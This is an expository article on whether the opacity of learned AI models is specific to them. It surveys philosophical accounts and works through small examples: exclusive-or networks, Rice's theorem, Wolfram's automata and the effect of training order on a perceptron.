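# Opacity specific to learned AI models

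## What it means to call a learned model opaque

A computer model is opaque when the people who build, use or study it cannot say how it gets from an input to an output. Complaints of opacity have become common with machine learning, in which a computer extracts regularities from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million particle collisions a second, of which physicists keep about 100. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a working group there was considering using deep learning, a branch of machine learning, to choose which collisions to keep. Some physicists who wanted to check and understand the procedure called the change "a nightmare".

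Researchers disagree about where this opacity comes from, and Greif sorts their positions in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Some treat opacity as a technical problem that better computational methods could solve. Others think it is essential, either to all computation or only to particular types of AI system. A *specificity claim* says that some source of opacity belongs to learned models, or to one kind of them, and not to computation in general. Whether such a claim is true is a separate question from whether people can overcome the opacity, since opacity specific to learned models could be overcome with effort, and opacity that nobody will ever overcome could be common to all computation.

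### Written programs and learned models

Suppose somebody wants a program that compares two switches, each off (0) or on (1), and outputs 1 when exactly one is on. Logicians call this function *exclusive-or*. A programmer can write it in one line: if the two inputs differ, output 1; otherwise output 0. Anyone who reads that line can see how the program gets its output. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast rule-based algorithms, whose creators fully determine their predictions, with machine learning algorithms, whose creators specify only how the algorithms learn to make predictions.

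A *learned model* is a function whose parameters a training procedure has set by running on data. The *parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. People still choose a good deal, including the data, the training procedure and the *architecture*, which is the form of the function before its parameters have values. The architecture at the centre of the debate is the *deep neural network*. It passes its input through several layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds them up together with a constant, the *bias*, and applies a nonlinear step to the sum. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as functions nested in one another:

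f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x))))

Here x is the input, each f with a subscript is a layer, and n is the depth of the network. The outermost function is the output layer and the others are hidden layers.

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones. Write J(θ) for the loss, where θ (theta) stands for all the parameters listed together. The standard method, gradient descent, repeats one update many times:

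θ′ = θ − ε ∇J(θ)

In this formula, θ′ is the list of parameters after the update. The gradient, ∇J(θ), is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Because of the minus sign, the update moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, ε (epsilon), is a small positive number that scales the step. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* defines the loss as the average of −ln p(y | x; θ) over a number of training examples, where p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the correct output y for the input x. An example adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is close to 1, and adds much more as the probability approaches 0. Since the training set may be huge, practitioners often compute each step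 on a small batch of examples. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working from the output layer back through the network with the chain rule of calculus.

Creel points out that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. People wrote every line of the first and can read it. Complaints about opacity mostly concern the second.

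### Two networks for one function

Exclusive-or is small enough for a reader to follow a network by hand. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output. The nonlinear step in the hidden units is max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. This architecture has nine parameters, which Schmidt-Thieme, in *Deep Forward Networks*, groups into four weights and two biases for the hidden units, then two weights and a bias for the output. Kang, in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives values for them that solve the problem:

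h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Different values in the same architecture solve it as well:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First network: h₁, h₂ | First network: output | Second network: h₁, h₂ | Second network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
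| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs for all four inputs but compute them differently. In the first network, h₁ counts the switches that are on, h₂ is positive only when both are on, and the output weight of −2 cancels the count in that case. The second network has one hidden unit for each way the switches can differ, so its hidden units distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), while those of the first network have the same values for both. A person who could only enter zeros and ones and read the outputs could not tell the networks apart. They can be distinguished with an input outside the original four, such as (0.5, 0.5), for which the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

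The training procedure needs little of this explanation, as a single step shows. Suppose training has reached the first network, except that the output weight of h₂ is −1 instead of −2. The output for (1, 1) is then 2 − 1 = 1, which is wrong, and the other three outputs are right. Schmidt-Thieme uses the average squared difference between the correct and actual outputs over the four inputs as the loss, which here is ¼. The gradient for the faulty weight is ½. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update changes the weight to −1 − 0.5 × ½ = −1.25. If the other eight parameters stay fixed, the loss falls to about 0.14, and each further step closes a quarter of the weight's remaining distance to −2. In a real run, all nine parameters can change together. Somebody who inspects the finished network can say that the weight cancels a double count, but the update that produced it used only the slope of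 the loss. Gradient descent would leave either finished network unchanged, because both have a loss of zero.

Reading the parameters is enough to recover the procedure when there are only nine of them, but not in a large network. Beisbart and Räz observe that scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network still do not understand its dynamics, because many units interact and their activity is hard to match to features that people recognise in the data.

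### Opaque to whom

Most later writers start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which Greif quotes in full. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at t. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X cannot know all of those elements because of its nature as an agent.

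Both definitions make opacity relative to an agent. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser gives the example of the human computers who worked in teams under Gaspard de Prony during the French Revolution, producing giant mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each computer needed to understand only one step, so the process as a whole could remain opaque to her, while the master mathematician could in principle check every step.

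Greif distinguishes two ways in which opacity depends on the agent. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want from a model, so an element relevant to one may not matter to another. Whole populations of agents also share limits on the amount and complexity of information they can process. Essential opacity rests on these shared limits, so it leaves open what another kind of agent could know. Humphreys was mainly concerned with humans and spoke of an "anthropocentric predicament", which San Pedro explains as the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that rely on computation. But Humphreys also allowed for a science that AI systems could follow and humans could not. Beisbart (2021), by contrast, counts a process as opaque to the degree that *humans* find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. An AI system may also be opaque to itself.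 Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) suggests that a running instance of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 currently lacks a clear view of its own underlying machinery.

Boge and Grünke restate the definitions in logical notation and replace "impossible" with "at no time". In their version, a process is essentially opaque to X if at every time X lacks some relevant piece of information. This avoids a debate about what impossibility means, but it counts a process as essentially opaque to someone who could have mastered it and never made the effort. Humphreys's original wording is therefore the better guide to whether opacity could be overcome. Boge and Grünke also define a stronger notion, fundamental opacity, which covers every possible agent at every time. They test it using Laplace's demon, an imagined being that can calculate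 everything.

The hardest phrase in the definition is "epistemically relevant". If the relevant elements of the first exclusive-or network are its nine parameters and the arithmetic, the network is transparent to anyone who can do the calculation by hand. If they include how training arrived at those values, a reader who has only the finished numbers is missing something, and the terms how-opacity and training-opacity describe this gap. The definition also does not settle whether the *role* of a parameter, such as cancelling a double count, is an element in addition to its value. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is opaque, because they want to know different things about it.

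### Burrell's three kinds and Creel's three levels

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the usual starting point for classifying opacity by its origin, distinguishes three kinds. The first comes from deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second comes from technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the person who receives it lacks the training to read it. The third remains even for skilled readers with full access. It arises from a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel). A model handles many quantities, or dimensions, at once, while a human reasoner wants a short account in meaningful terms.

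Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy and asks what skilled people with access to a system can know about it. She distinguishes three levels of this knowledge.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Genetic programming, in which candidate programs mutate and exchange parts over many generations, can produce an algorithm too long and unintuitive for anyone to understand. Hand-written climate models can also lack functional transparency, because modellers join separate sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, and add local fixes not motivated by theory to make the combined model run.

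*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists compared two standard software packages that implement the same model and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and examining the algorithm or the code would not reveal the fault.

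A system can have any one of these without the others. Humphreys had earlier described transparency as the ability to break a process into modular steps, each acceptable alone and in combination, and he expected this decomposition to reveal the algorithm as well. Creel disagrees, because a person can trace a program line by line and still not understand how the steps jointly produce the result. For example, given the weights and an image, an observer of a smaller neural network could trace the response of every unit and predict the classification, yet might have no idea why the classification succeeded or how much each unit contributed to it. Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency even when their implementation can be inspected.

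### Whether opacity is a property of the model

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine describe a "received view", held in most of the technical literature, that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine learning systems. On this view, the systems are opaque because they are complex and sub-symbolic, meaning that they work on numbers that do not individually stand for anything a person would name. Deep networks then count as black boxes, while decision trees, rule-based systems and linear models count as transparent.

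Facchini and Termine object that the ranking changes with the user's purpose. Neuroscientists who model human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models, because a network also shows how an architecture that works somewhat like a brain could carry out the high-level process. A molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease will find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither helps explain the biological mechanism. Facchini and Termine suggest that the received view seems natural because most researchers on explainable AI are computer scientists, who usually want to understand a system's inner workings and check its reliability.

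The cases establish that nobody can call a model opaque without at least a tacit purpose in mind. They are less effective against the view that learned models have an opacity of their own, because both cases change what the user is trying to understand. The neuroscientist asks about the brain and the biologist about the cell. Facchini and Termine later separate *access opacity*, which concerns the structure and functioning of the system, from *link opacity*, which concerns what the system reveals about the phenomenon it models. The biologist's complaint is about link opacity. If the purpose is always to find out how a particular model turns a particular input into its output, a small decision tree and a large network again differ in opacity. Facchini and Termine acknowledge this when they say that checking inner workings is easier on simple symbolic models.

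The received view has a less vulnerable version. Beisbart and Räz describe a broader notion of opacity, taken from Beisbart, as a method's disposition to resist epistemic access. Dispositions are relative, but they also have a basis in the thing that has them. Sugar is soluble in water but not in oil, and its molecular structure explains both facts. Similarly, a model could be opaque only to certain agents with certain purposes, and some property of the model could still explain why those agents fail to gain access.

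### Three questions for every proposed source

Anyone who proposes a source of opacity should say which property produces the opacity, for which agents it does so, and whether systems that nobody trained have the same opacity. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Søgaard asks a stricter version of the first question, namely which properties of a deep network are *sufficient* for its opacity. These questions also matter in practice. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023), Mann, Crook and colleagues suggest that the best strategy for achieving transparency can differ from case to case.

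Two of the kinds of opacity Burrell describes, secrecy and technical illiteracy, are not specific to learned models. Secrecy occurs when an owner withholds information. It affects outsiders but not the owner's engineers, and a bank can keep hand-written lending rules as secret as a trained network. Technical illiteracy affects people who lack the relevant skills, whatever sort of program they face.

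The mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning is harder to judge. It affects experts, and Burrell ties it to machine learning. But training alone cannot be what makes a model opaque. Beisbart and Räz note that humans can understand small decision trees, which are learned models, and gradient descent could have produced either of the exclusive-or networks above. Perhaps the cause is high dimension, or high dimension combined with training. Opacity in Humphreys's sense certainly extends well beyond learned models. He framed his definition for computer simulations, whose rules people had written, and human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense, according to an earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026).

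## The opacity that all large computations share

A computer simulation calculates step by step how a system behaves, following rules that people wrote. It has what the philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls *algorithmic transparency*, meaning that rules fix every step and anyone with the code can inspect them. Such simulations can still be opaque. If a simulation and a neural network are opaque for the same reason, that reason cannot be training, because the simulation's rules were written rather than learned.

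### A million lines of readable code

ATLAS is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. Its physicists simulate collisions to design equipment, guide searches and estimate what the detector would register if no new physics were involved. An *event generator* first simulates the collision itself. Constituents of two protons scatter off each other and set off a shower of further particles, these combine into composite particles, and the unstable ones decay. A *detector simulation* then calculates how the remaining particles interact with the detector's material.

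Boge and Grünke estimate that about a million lines of code, in several programming languages, can matter for the full simulation. Presumably no one person will ever review them all. A compiler also has to translate the lines into machine instructions, and the translated code may be a hundred times as long.

The submodels also differ in kind. Some rest on fundamental theory, others only summarise observed behaviour, and some are functions whose free parameters physicists have fitted to measurements. If an automatic procedure did the fitting, such a function is itself a small learned model, so even this simulation is not purely hand-written. Physicists must also make choices that theory leaves open. They can order the steps of the shower by the angle between particles or by their momentum across the beam. They must also choose where to stop the shower, because certain quantities would otherwise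 become infinite. For the formation of composite particles, where the usual calculations fail, they pick one of several approximate models, each with more free parameters. Twenty independent choices between two options would give over a million possible set-ups. Anyone can read the rule that each choice selects, but it is hard to tell what the choices do in combination. The documentation is often sloppy, and too many people wrote the code for a newcomer to ask them all.

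Physicists have nevertheless overcome much of this opacity. In the main software framework, the 250,000 lines of code specific to ATLAS simulations come with some 70,000 lines of comments. Automatic tests, some run daily, check the components separately and together. The physicists also knew what each part was for, which helped them foresee errors. For example, the calculations of the first scattering and of the shower can produce the same final state, which would then be counted twice, so the program rejects the surplus events. Boge and Grünke conclude that members of a skilled group can divide the work and share the results in accessible form until each understands much of the whole. They suspect that this may be harder in climate science, because it depends largely on field observations and its models start from many different assumptions.

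Opacity of this kind also occurs without computers, because people in any complex research accept results whose derivation they have not followed. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, introduced his diagrams without a rigorous justification. Freeman Dyson supplied one, but Feynman admitted privately that he had never thoroughly understood Dyson's proofs.

### Three formulas for opacity

In Boge and Grünke's formulas, p is a process, X an agent, t a time and i a piece of information about p. N(X, t) = n means that X has nature n at t, where an agent's nature is its set of abilities and limits. K(X, i, t) means that X knows i at t, and R(i, X, t) that i is epistemically relevant to X at t. The first formula defines ordinary opacity:

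O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [N(X, t) = n ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)]

In words: p is opaque to X at t exactly when there is some piece of information about p that is relevant to X at t and that X, who then has nature n, does not know. The mention of X's nature makes no difference here, as Boge and Grünke admit, but it matters in the formula for essential opacity:

O_e(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))]

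In words, p is essentially opaque to X exactly when, at every time X has nature n, X lacks some relevant piece of information. The order of the symbols allows the missing piece to differ from one time to another. Suppose that every line of a program is relevant to a physicist, and that she reads them all in turn but forgets the first before she reaches the last. She knows every line at some point, but at every moment she lacks some line, so the program is, oddly, essentially opaque to her.

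The formula covers only the times at which X has nature n, so someone who acquired a vastly better memory could learn everything without contradicting it. Boge and Grünke want to allow for this. They considered treating an agent's nature as the set of all states it could ever reach, but rejected this because the definition would then amount to little more than "X cannot know this if X cannot know this".

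The formula for fundamental opacity is:

O_f(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))]

This means that every agent, whatever its nature, lacks some relevant piece of information at every time. (The n must now stand for any nature.) Boge and Grünke are not certain that anything is opaque in this sense. Their possible example comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

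### Laplace's demon and the program

Boge and Grünke need only a limited version of the demon that Pierre-Simon de Laplace imagined in 1814. This demon knows a program's starting conditions, computes vastly faster than any human and can analyse the errors that hardware and software introduce.

Boge and Grünke's argument starts from algorithmic transparency. Rules fix every step of the ATLAS simulation, so the demon could work through all of it. The same is true of a neural network, including its training, provided that the demon knows the data and the initial parameters. Like a simulation, a network can be too complex for a human to follow. One that physicists tested in the search for new particles had five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives more than two trillion paths through those layers. But the demon could follow them all. Since at least one possible agent would have access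 to everything relevant, neither the simulation nor the network is fundamentally opaque. Boge and Grünke call opacity *contingent* when it depends, as it does here, on the limits of particular agents.

One gap in the argument is that carrying out a calculation is not the same as understanding it. Boge and Grünke count information as relevant if it justifies accepting an output or gives insight into how the input leads to it. They explain insight with Feynman's remark that a person understands an equation if they can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it. A demon that solves everything might never acquire this ability. Boge and Grünke concede this in a footnote, but reply that a record of every step is an excellent basis for understanding.

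The reply is stronger than they make it, because the demon can also experiment. It could alter one weight of an exclusive-or network and see which inputs then give wrong answers, to discover what the weight is for. By repeating such tests for every combination of parameters and inputs, it could learn how any finite network would respond to any change. It is hard to name a fact about how the network gets from input to output that the demon would still not know.

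But the argument shows much less about people. A calculation is only contingently opaque even if it would take all of humanity longer than the age of the universe. Boge and Grünke infer from the continuity between humans and the demon that humans can overcome contingent opacity "to a certain degree", and ATLAS is their best evidence. The ATLAS physicists, however, succeeded by relying on parts that somebody had written for a known purpose and could document and test, not by calculating faster. Whether people can understand a trained network in the same way depends on whether it has such parts, and the demon's speed doesn't affect that.

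### What the elementary steps leave out

Greif traces another source of opacity to the universality of the computer. One machine can model almost anything because it builds every computation from the same small set of operations. Greif compares these operations to the letters of an alphabet, which have no meaning until they form part of a word, whereas a single brushstroke in a painting may stand for an object. A multiplication inside a computer could belong to a weather forecast or a payroll, and different sets of operations can perform the same task. A complete list of operations is therefore not enough to determine what a model represents, and people need outside knowledge to interpret it.

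All digital computation is universal in this sense, so universality alone cannot make learned models more opaque than other programs. ATLAS seems to be a counterexample to Greif's claim that people can establish what a computer model represents only at the level of its interpreted output. Its programmers wrote separate parts for the scattering, the shower and the decays, so a reader of the code knows what an intermediate result stands for before the final output appears. The elementary operations are meaningless, as Greif says, but programmers can assign meanings at higher levels. Greif regards deep networks as the extreme case, because they are highly complex and their designers do not try to make the elements resemble anything in the phenomenon.

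Boge and Grünke also describe *model-opacity*, which even the demon might not overcome. Suppose a trained network, running on collisions at unexplored energies, signals an unexpected phenomenon. Physicists could know everything about the network's calculations and still have no theory of what produced the signal, and no known algorithm would derive one from it. Boge and Grünke suspect, but do not conclude, that this opacity is fundamental. They do not think it is unique to machine learning. Johann Balmer found a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen in 1885, but physicists could not explain why it held until quantum theory. In both cases, what physicists fail to understand is the physical world, so model-opacity does not contradict the claim that the demon could understand the network itself.

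### Rice's theorem

The modest demon is a very fast calculator, but even it cannot answer some questions about programs in general. The main result is Rice's theorem, for which *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) defines two terms. A property of programs is *extensional* if it depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs with the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. A property is *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial extensional property. "Computes exclusive-or" is such a property. "Contains a weight of −2" is not extensional, since only one of the two exclusive-or networks contains that weight, and anyone can check for it by reading the weights.

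*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program computes exclusive-or. Take any program A and input w, and write a new program B that first runs A on w. If A halts, B then computes the exclusive-or of its own input. If A never halts, B outputs nothing. Checking B would therefore determine whether A halts on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

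The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not make every particular case undecidable.

The theorem does not apply to a network of fixed size and finite precision. If the network takes d numbers of b bits each, it has 2^(bd) possible inputs. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps, so somebody with enough time could record the output for every input and use the resulting table to answer any extensional question. The table has four rows for exclusive-or, but 2^6272, or about 10^1888, for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades each. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10^80. The amount of work makes compiling such a table impossible in practice, though not in principle. Whether cleverer methods could avoid that work is a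 question for complexity theory, the study of how much calculation problems require.

A language model that keeps reading its own output can run indefinitely. But if it has a limited window of text, finite precision and a fixed rule for picking the next word, it has only finitely many states. It must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and an observer with enough time could find out which. This changes if the system can store and retrieve unlimited information. Such systems can, as a class, carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

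Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of the theorem for recurrent networks, which feed results back into their own later steps. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether small changes of input leave its output nearly the same. However, their networks have unlimited storage and need not halt. The networks also contain the instructions of an ordinary counting machine, in addition to the usual weighted sums and nonlinear steps. The proof gets its generality by running an ordinary program on those instructions and does not use learned weights. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) reaches a similar result for deciding whether a neural circuit has some desired input-output behaviour. It also relies on an assumption of infinity, which makes the circuits as powerful as Turing machines.

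The limit can matter to people who test trained systems. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes agents with neural controllers that work on an unbounded grid. All six training runs reached their set length limits of 5,000 or 1,000 digits. Reaching such a limit cannot in general prove that an agent has learned a procedure exactly. No algorithm can take the descriptions of any two such agents and return an input length such that, if the agents agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. This is also true when a person wrote both agents.

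Rice's theorem thus weakens Boge and Grünke's argument on one point. The demon can follow any run that ends, but if it can perform only finitely many steps, however fast, it has no general method for answering questions about everything an unbounded program might do, even though rules fix every step of that program. Since this is equally true of hand-written and learned programs, Rice's theorem does not support the claim that learned models have a specific kind of opacity.

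### Computational irreducibility

A second proposed limit can affect finite systems. A computation is *irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome in appreciably fewer steps than it takes to run it. If such a system may run without bound, people can learn its distant future only by waiting, and may never learn whether it will stop. A run of a fixed-size network is short, so anyone with a computer can find a single output, but irreducibility would rule out an account of the calculation much simpler than the calculation itself.

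Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) is the most developed attempt to explain the opacity of learned models in this way. Wolfram simplifies learning systems until he can draw everything that happens inside them. He begins with a conventional network of about 100 parameters that computes a simple function with jumps. He then limits each unit to input from at most two others, and training still succeeds. The intermediate values of this sparser network fit in one picture, but Wolfram finds it no easier to say how they produce the answer.

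Next, Wolfram gives up continuous numbers and gradients. A *cellular automaton* is a row of coloured cells. At each step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Wolfram looks for a rule whose pattern dies out after exactly 40 steps. He starts from a rule that does nothing and repeatedly changes one of its 27 entries at random, discarding any change that takes the lifetime further from 40. The search succeeds, and repeated searches find quite different rules. None appears to follow a procedure that an engineer would recognise.

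In another experiment, each cell at each step uses one of two rules, and the search flips these choices one at a time until a pattern survives for exactly 50 steps. A person can build a simple solution by using the second rule once, in the right place. The search normally misses this solution and finds a more complicated one that happens to work. With 50,000 random changes, Wolfram also gets an array of rules that comes close to computing his original function from examples.

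He concludes that training samples from the enormous variety of complicated behaviour that simple rules can generate and keeps whatever gives the right results, rather than building mechanisms. In his account, irreducibility makes this variety rich enough for a blind search to succeed. It also means that people can expect no "general narrative explanation" of what the search has found, though it may be possible to describe limited parts more simply.

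The experiments give good evidence that a system can be hard to explain without being large, continuous or trained by gradient descent. They also show that opacity does not require undecidability. Wolfram runs one of his arrays on every possible input and tabulates the outcomes. With that table he can answer any question about what the array computes, but he still cannot identify a mechanism.

Wolfram's explanation is less convincing. He concludes from looking at pictures that a mechanism is absent, but failing to see a pattern does not prove that there is none. He also argues from small arrays to large networks by analogy. More importantly, irreducibility cannot account for the experiment with two rules, because that task had a simple solution that anyone could understand. Irreducibility may explain why complicated solutions are so plentiful. To explain why the system ended up with one of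 them, Wolfram has to add that the search judged candidates only by their results, whereas a human designer would have preferred the simple one. The opacity therefore comes partly from how the system was found. This source of opacity is not specific to learned models, since the search for a lifetime of 40 used a target and no data, and Wolfram draws the same conclusion about biological evolution.

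### How much of the complaint this explains

Physicists relied on inscrutable computations before deep learning. Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging over many random trials, and some of these simulations had steps that nobody could follow in practice. Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that the debate over them was also relevant to neural networks. If physicists could make good use of a simulation they could not follow, inscrutability alone was no reason to reject a network.

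Schliesser takes a similar view of language models in a June 2026 post on Crooked Timber. Governments and companies have long had to manage processes that no one person can survey, and he expects language models to intensify this problem without creating a new kind of governance problem. But he sees a practical loss in investigating failures. Air crash investigators can work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorders, while investigators of a failure involving a language model may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states caused the output. A commenter who works in operations research objects that the difference is larger than Schliesser allows. The commenter says an expert can explain an unexpected result of an ordinary optimisation model by tracing how the inputs combined under its rules, but for a machine learning model can only point to how well it was trained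 and how it scores on average. This is one practitioner's testimony, though it fits the contrast with ATLAS, where physicists could consult the purpose of each part.

Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) collects statements by working scientists about the opacity of machine learning, which describe various difficulties, such as trouble predicting a model's outcomes accurately. Beisbart treats these difficulties as symptoms and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is one of several causes of the symptoms. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative descriptions of these models above the level of individual calculations. He leaves open whether "opacity" should cover all the difficulties or name one especially important cause. His chapter opens a volume edited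 by Durán and Pozzi (2026) and is followed by Nico Formanek's *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Opacity*.

Opacity specific to learned models is more likely to come from the missing descriptions. The people who wrote the ATLAS code had a description of what each part should do before they wrote it. For a trained network, researchers have to find such a description after training, if one exists.

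## Training as a source of opacity

One explanation of opacity starts from the fact that nobody writes the rule a learned model follows, so there is no author to ask about it and no code comment to consult.

In a 2004 passage that Boge and Grünke quote, Humphreys gave an early version of this explanation for *connectionist* models, which are neural networks used as models of thought. Critics had argued that such networks cannot explain how the mind achieves what it does. Humphreys traced the problem partly to inscrutable hidden units and partly to "the lack of an explicit algorithm linking the initial inputs with the final outputs". He meant an algorithm at the level at which people describe the inputs and outputs. Boge and Grünke point out that there is one at the level of programming.

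Boge and Grünke add another source of opacity, which they call opacity induced by the method. Scientists who build a simulation adjust it repeatedly themselves. In a neural network, gradient descent adjusts the parameters, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes through the data, and no researcher directs the individual steps. It seems impossible to recover these steps from the final parameter values or from a researcher's records. Complexity contributes to this opacity, but Boge and Grünke deny that it is the whole cause.

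The lack of human direction is weak evidence of an opacity specific to learned models. The ATLAS simulation also runs without anyone intervening between steps, and physicists fitted some of its functions to measurements. Researchers who train networks usually still choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate by hand. The missing history of how training shaped the model is a better candidate for such an opacity. In later work of his own, Boge uses the term *how-opacity* for not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data. Søgaard defines a similar notion, *training-opacity*, meaning that experts cannot say on inspection how, in general, the training data produced the parameters. He distinguishes it from *inference-opacity*, where experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, a model gives its outputs for its inputs.

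### Two models from the same two examples

A very small model can be training-opaque and still easy to read. A *perceptron* is a single-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. This example uses a perceptron with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no bias. For an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Training presents one example at a time. If the perceptron classifies the example correctly, the weights stay as they are. If it makes an error, or if the sum is exactly zero, the procedure adds the label times the input to the weights:

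w′ = w + yx

Here w is the pair of weights, x is the input and y is its label. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and there are two training examples. Example A has input (1, 0) and label +1, and example B has input (−1, −1) and label −1.

| Order | First example | Second example | Final weights | Sum and output for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Sum 0, a tie: weights become (1, 0) | Sum −1, correct: no change | (1, 0) | 1, so +1 |
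| B, then A | Sum 0, a tie: weights become (1, 1) | Sum 1, correct: no change | (1, 1) | −1, so −1 |

Both models now classify both examples correctly, so further passes through the data don't change them. But they classify the new point (1, −2) differently, and the only difference in their training was the order of the examples.

Anyone can read either model. The first outputs +1 when the first number is positive, and the second does so when the two numbers have a positive sum. But the weights (1, 1) do not show how they arose. They could have come from training on B alone, from training on B and then A, or from a programmer typing them in. Someone who also has the examples and the starting weights can try both orders and see which one produces these weights. With ten examples there are more than 3.6 million orders to try, and with twenty there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸.

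### Which learned models have training-opacity

Søgaard attributes training-opacity to *incrementality*, which means training on small batches of data in an order that can affect the result. In his view, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because each parameter may reflect thousands or millions of examples, presented in a random order that nobody recorded.

Many learned models are not training-opaque. A *naive Bayes* classifier, for example, sorts inputs using probabilities calculated from counts in the training data. If 40 of 200 spam messages in the training set contain the word "free", the corresponding parameter is 40/200 = 0.2, and shuffling the messages does not change it. A classifier with a million such parameters would be too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, but a person could still explain any one of them by pointing to a count. Søgaard therefore concludes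 that size alone does not make a model training-opaque.

Learning from examples one at a time is also not enough to produce training-opacity. Several algorithms build decision trees this way. With two of them, ID4 and ID5, the order of the examples can affect the tree. A third, ID5R, is guaranteed to build the same tree whatever the order, so anyone who has the training set can account for the tree without knowing the order in which the examples arrived. Training-opacity is therefore a property of one kind of training, the kind normally used for deep networks, rather than of learned models in general.

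The opacity of a network's training history also depends partly on record-keeping. A training program can save the starting parameters, the order of the batches and the parameters at intervals. Søgaard accepts that a network's history is accessible to those who have such a record. Without one, greater ability may not help. Even Laplace's demon, given only the weights (1, 1), could not tell which history produced them, because several could have.

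If the record of training is complete, the problem is its size. Søgaard estimates that summarising the history of a network with n parameters, trained on m batches, means summarising at least m × n² interactions, or 10¹⁸ if m and n are both a million. He suggests instead predicting the finished parameters from a small number, d, of characteristics of the dataset. This reduces the task to d × n quantities, or 50 million if d is 50. But such a prediction skips the steps of training, and a list of a million predicted parameters may still be too long to understand.

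A person's training history is far more thoroughly lost than a network's, which engineers can choose to record. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She may now diagnose the condition partly from eyebrows without knowing it, and she may no longer remember the patients' faces. Nobody could reconstruct how she acquired the habit without a recording of much of her life.

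Boge holds that how-opacity is continuous with the opacity of simulations, because it is a matter of how complex an algorithm is. This shifts the emphasis from his earlier work with Grünke, which described the opacity induced by the method as different in kind from that of simulations, though continuous with that of other scientific technology. The later view fits the perceptron better, because the perceptron's whole training takes two steps, and writing them down fully explains where the weights came from.

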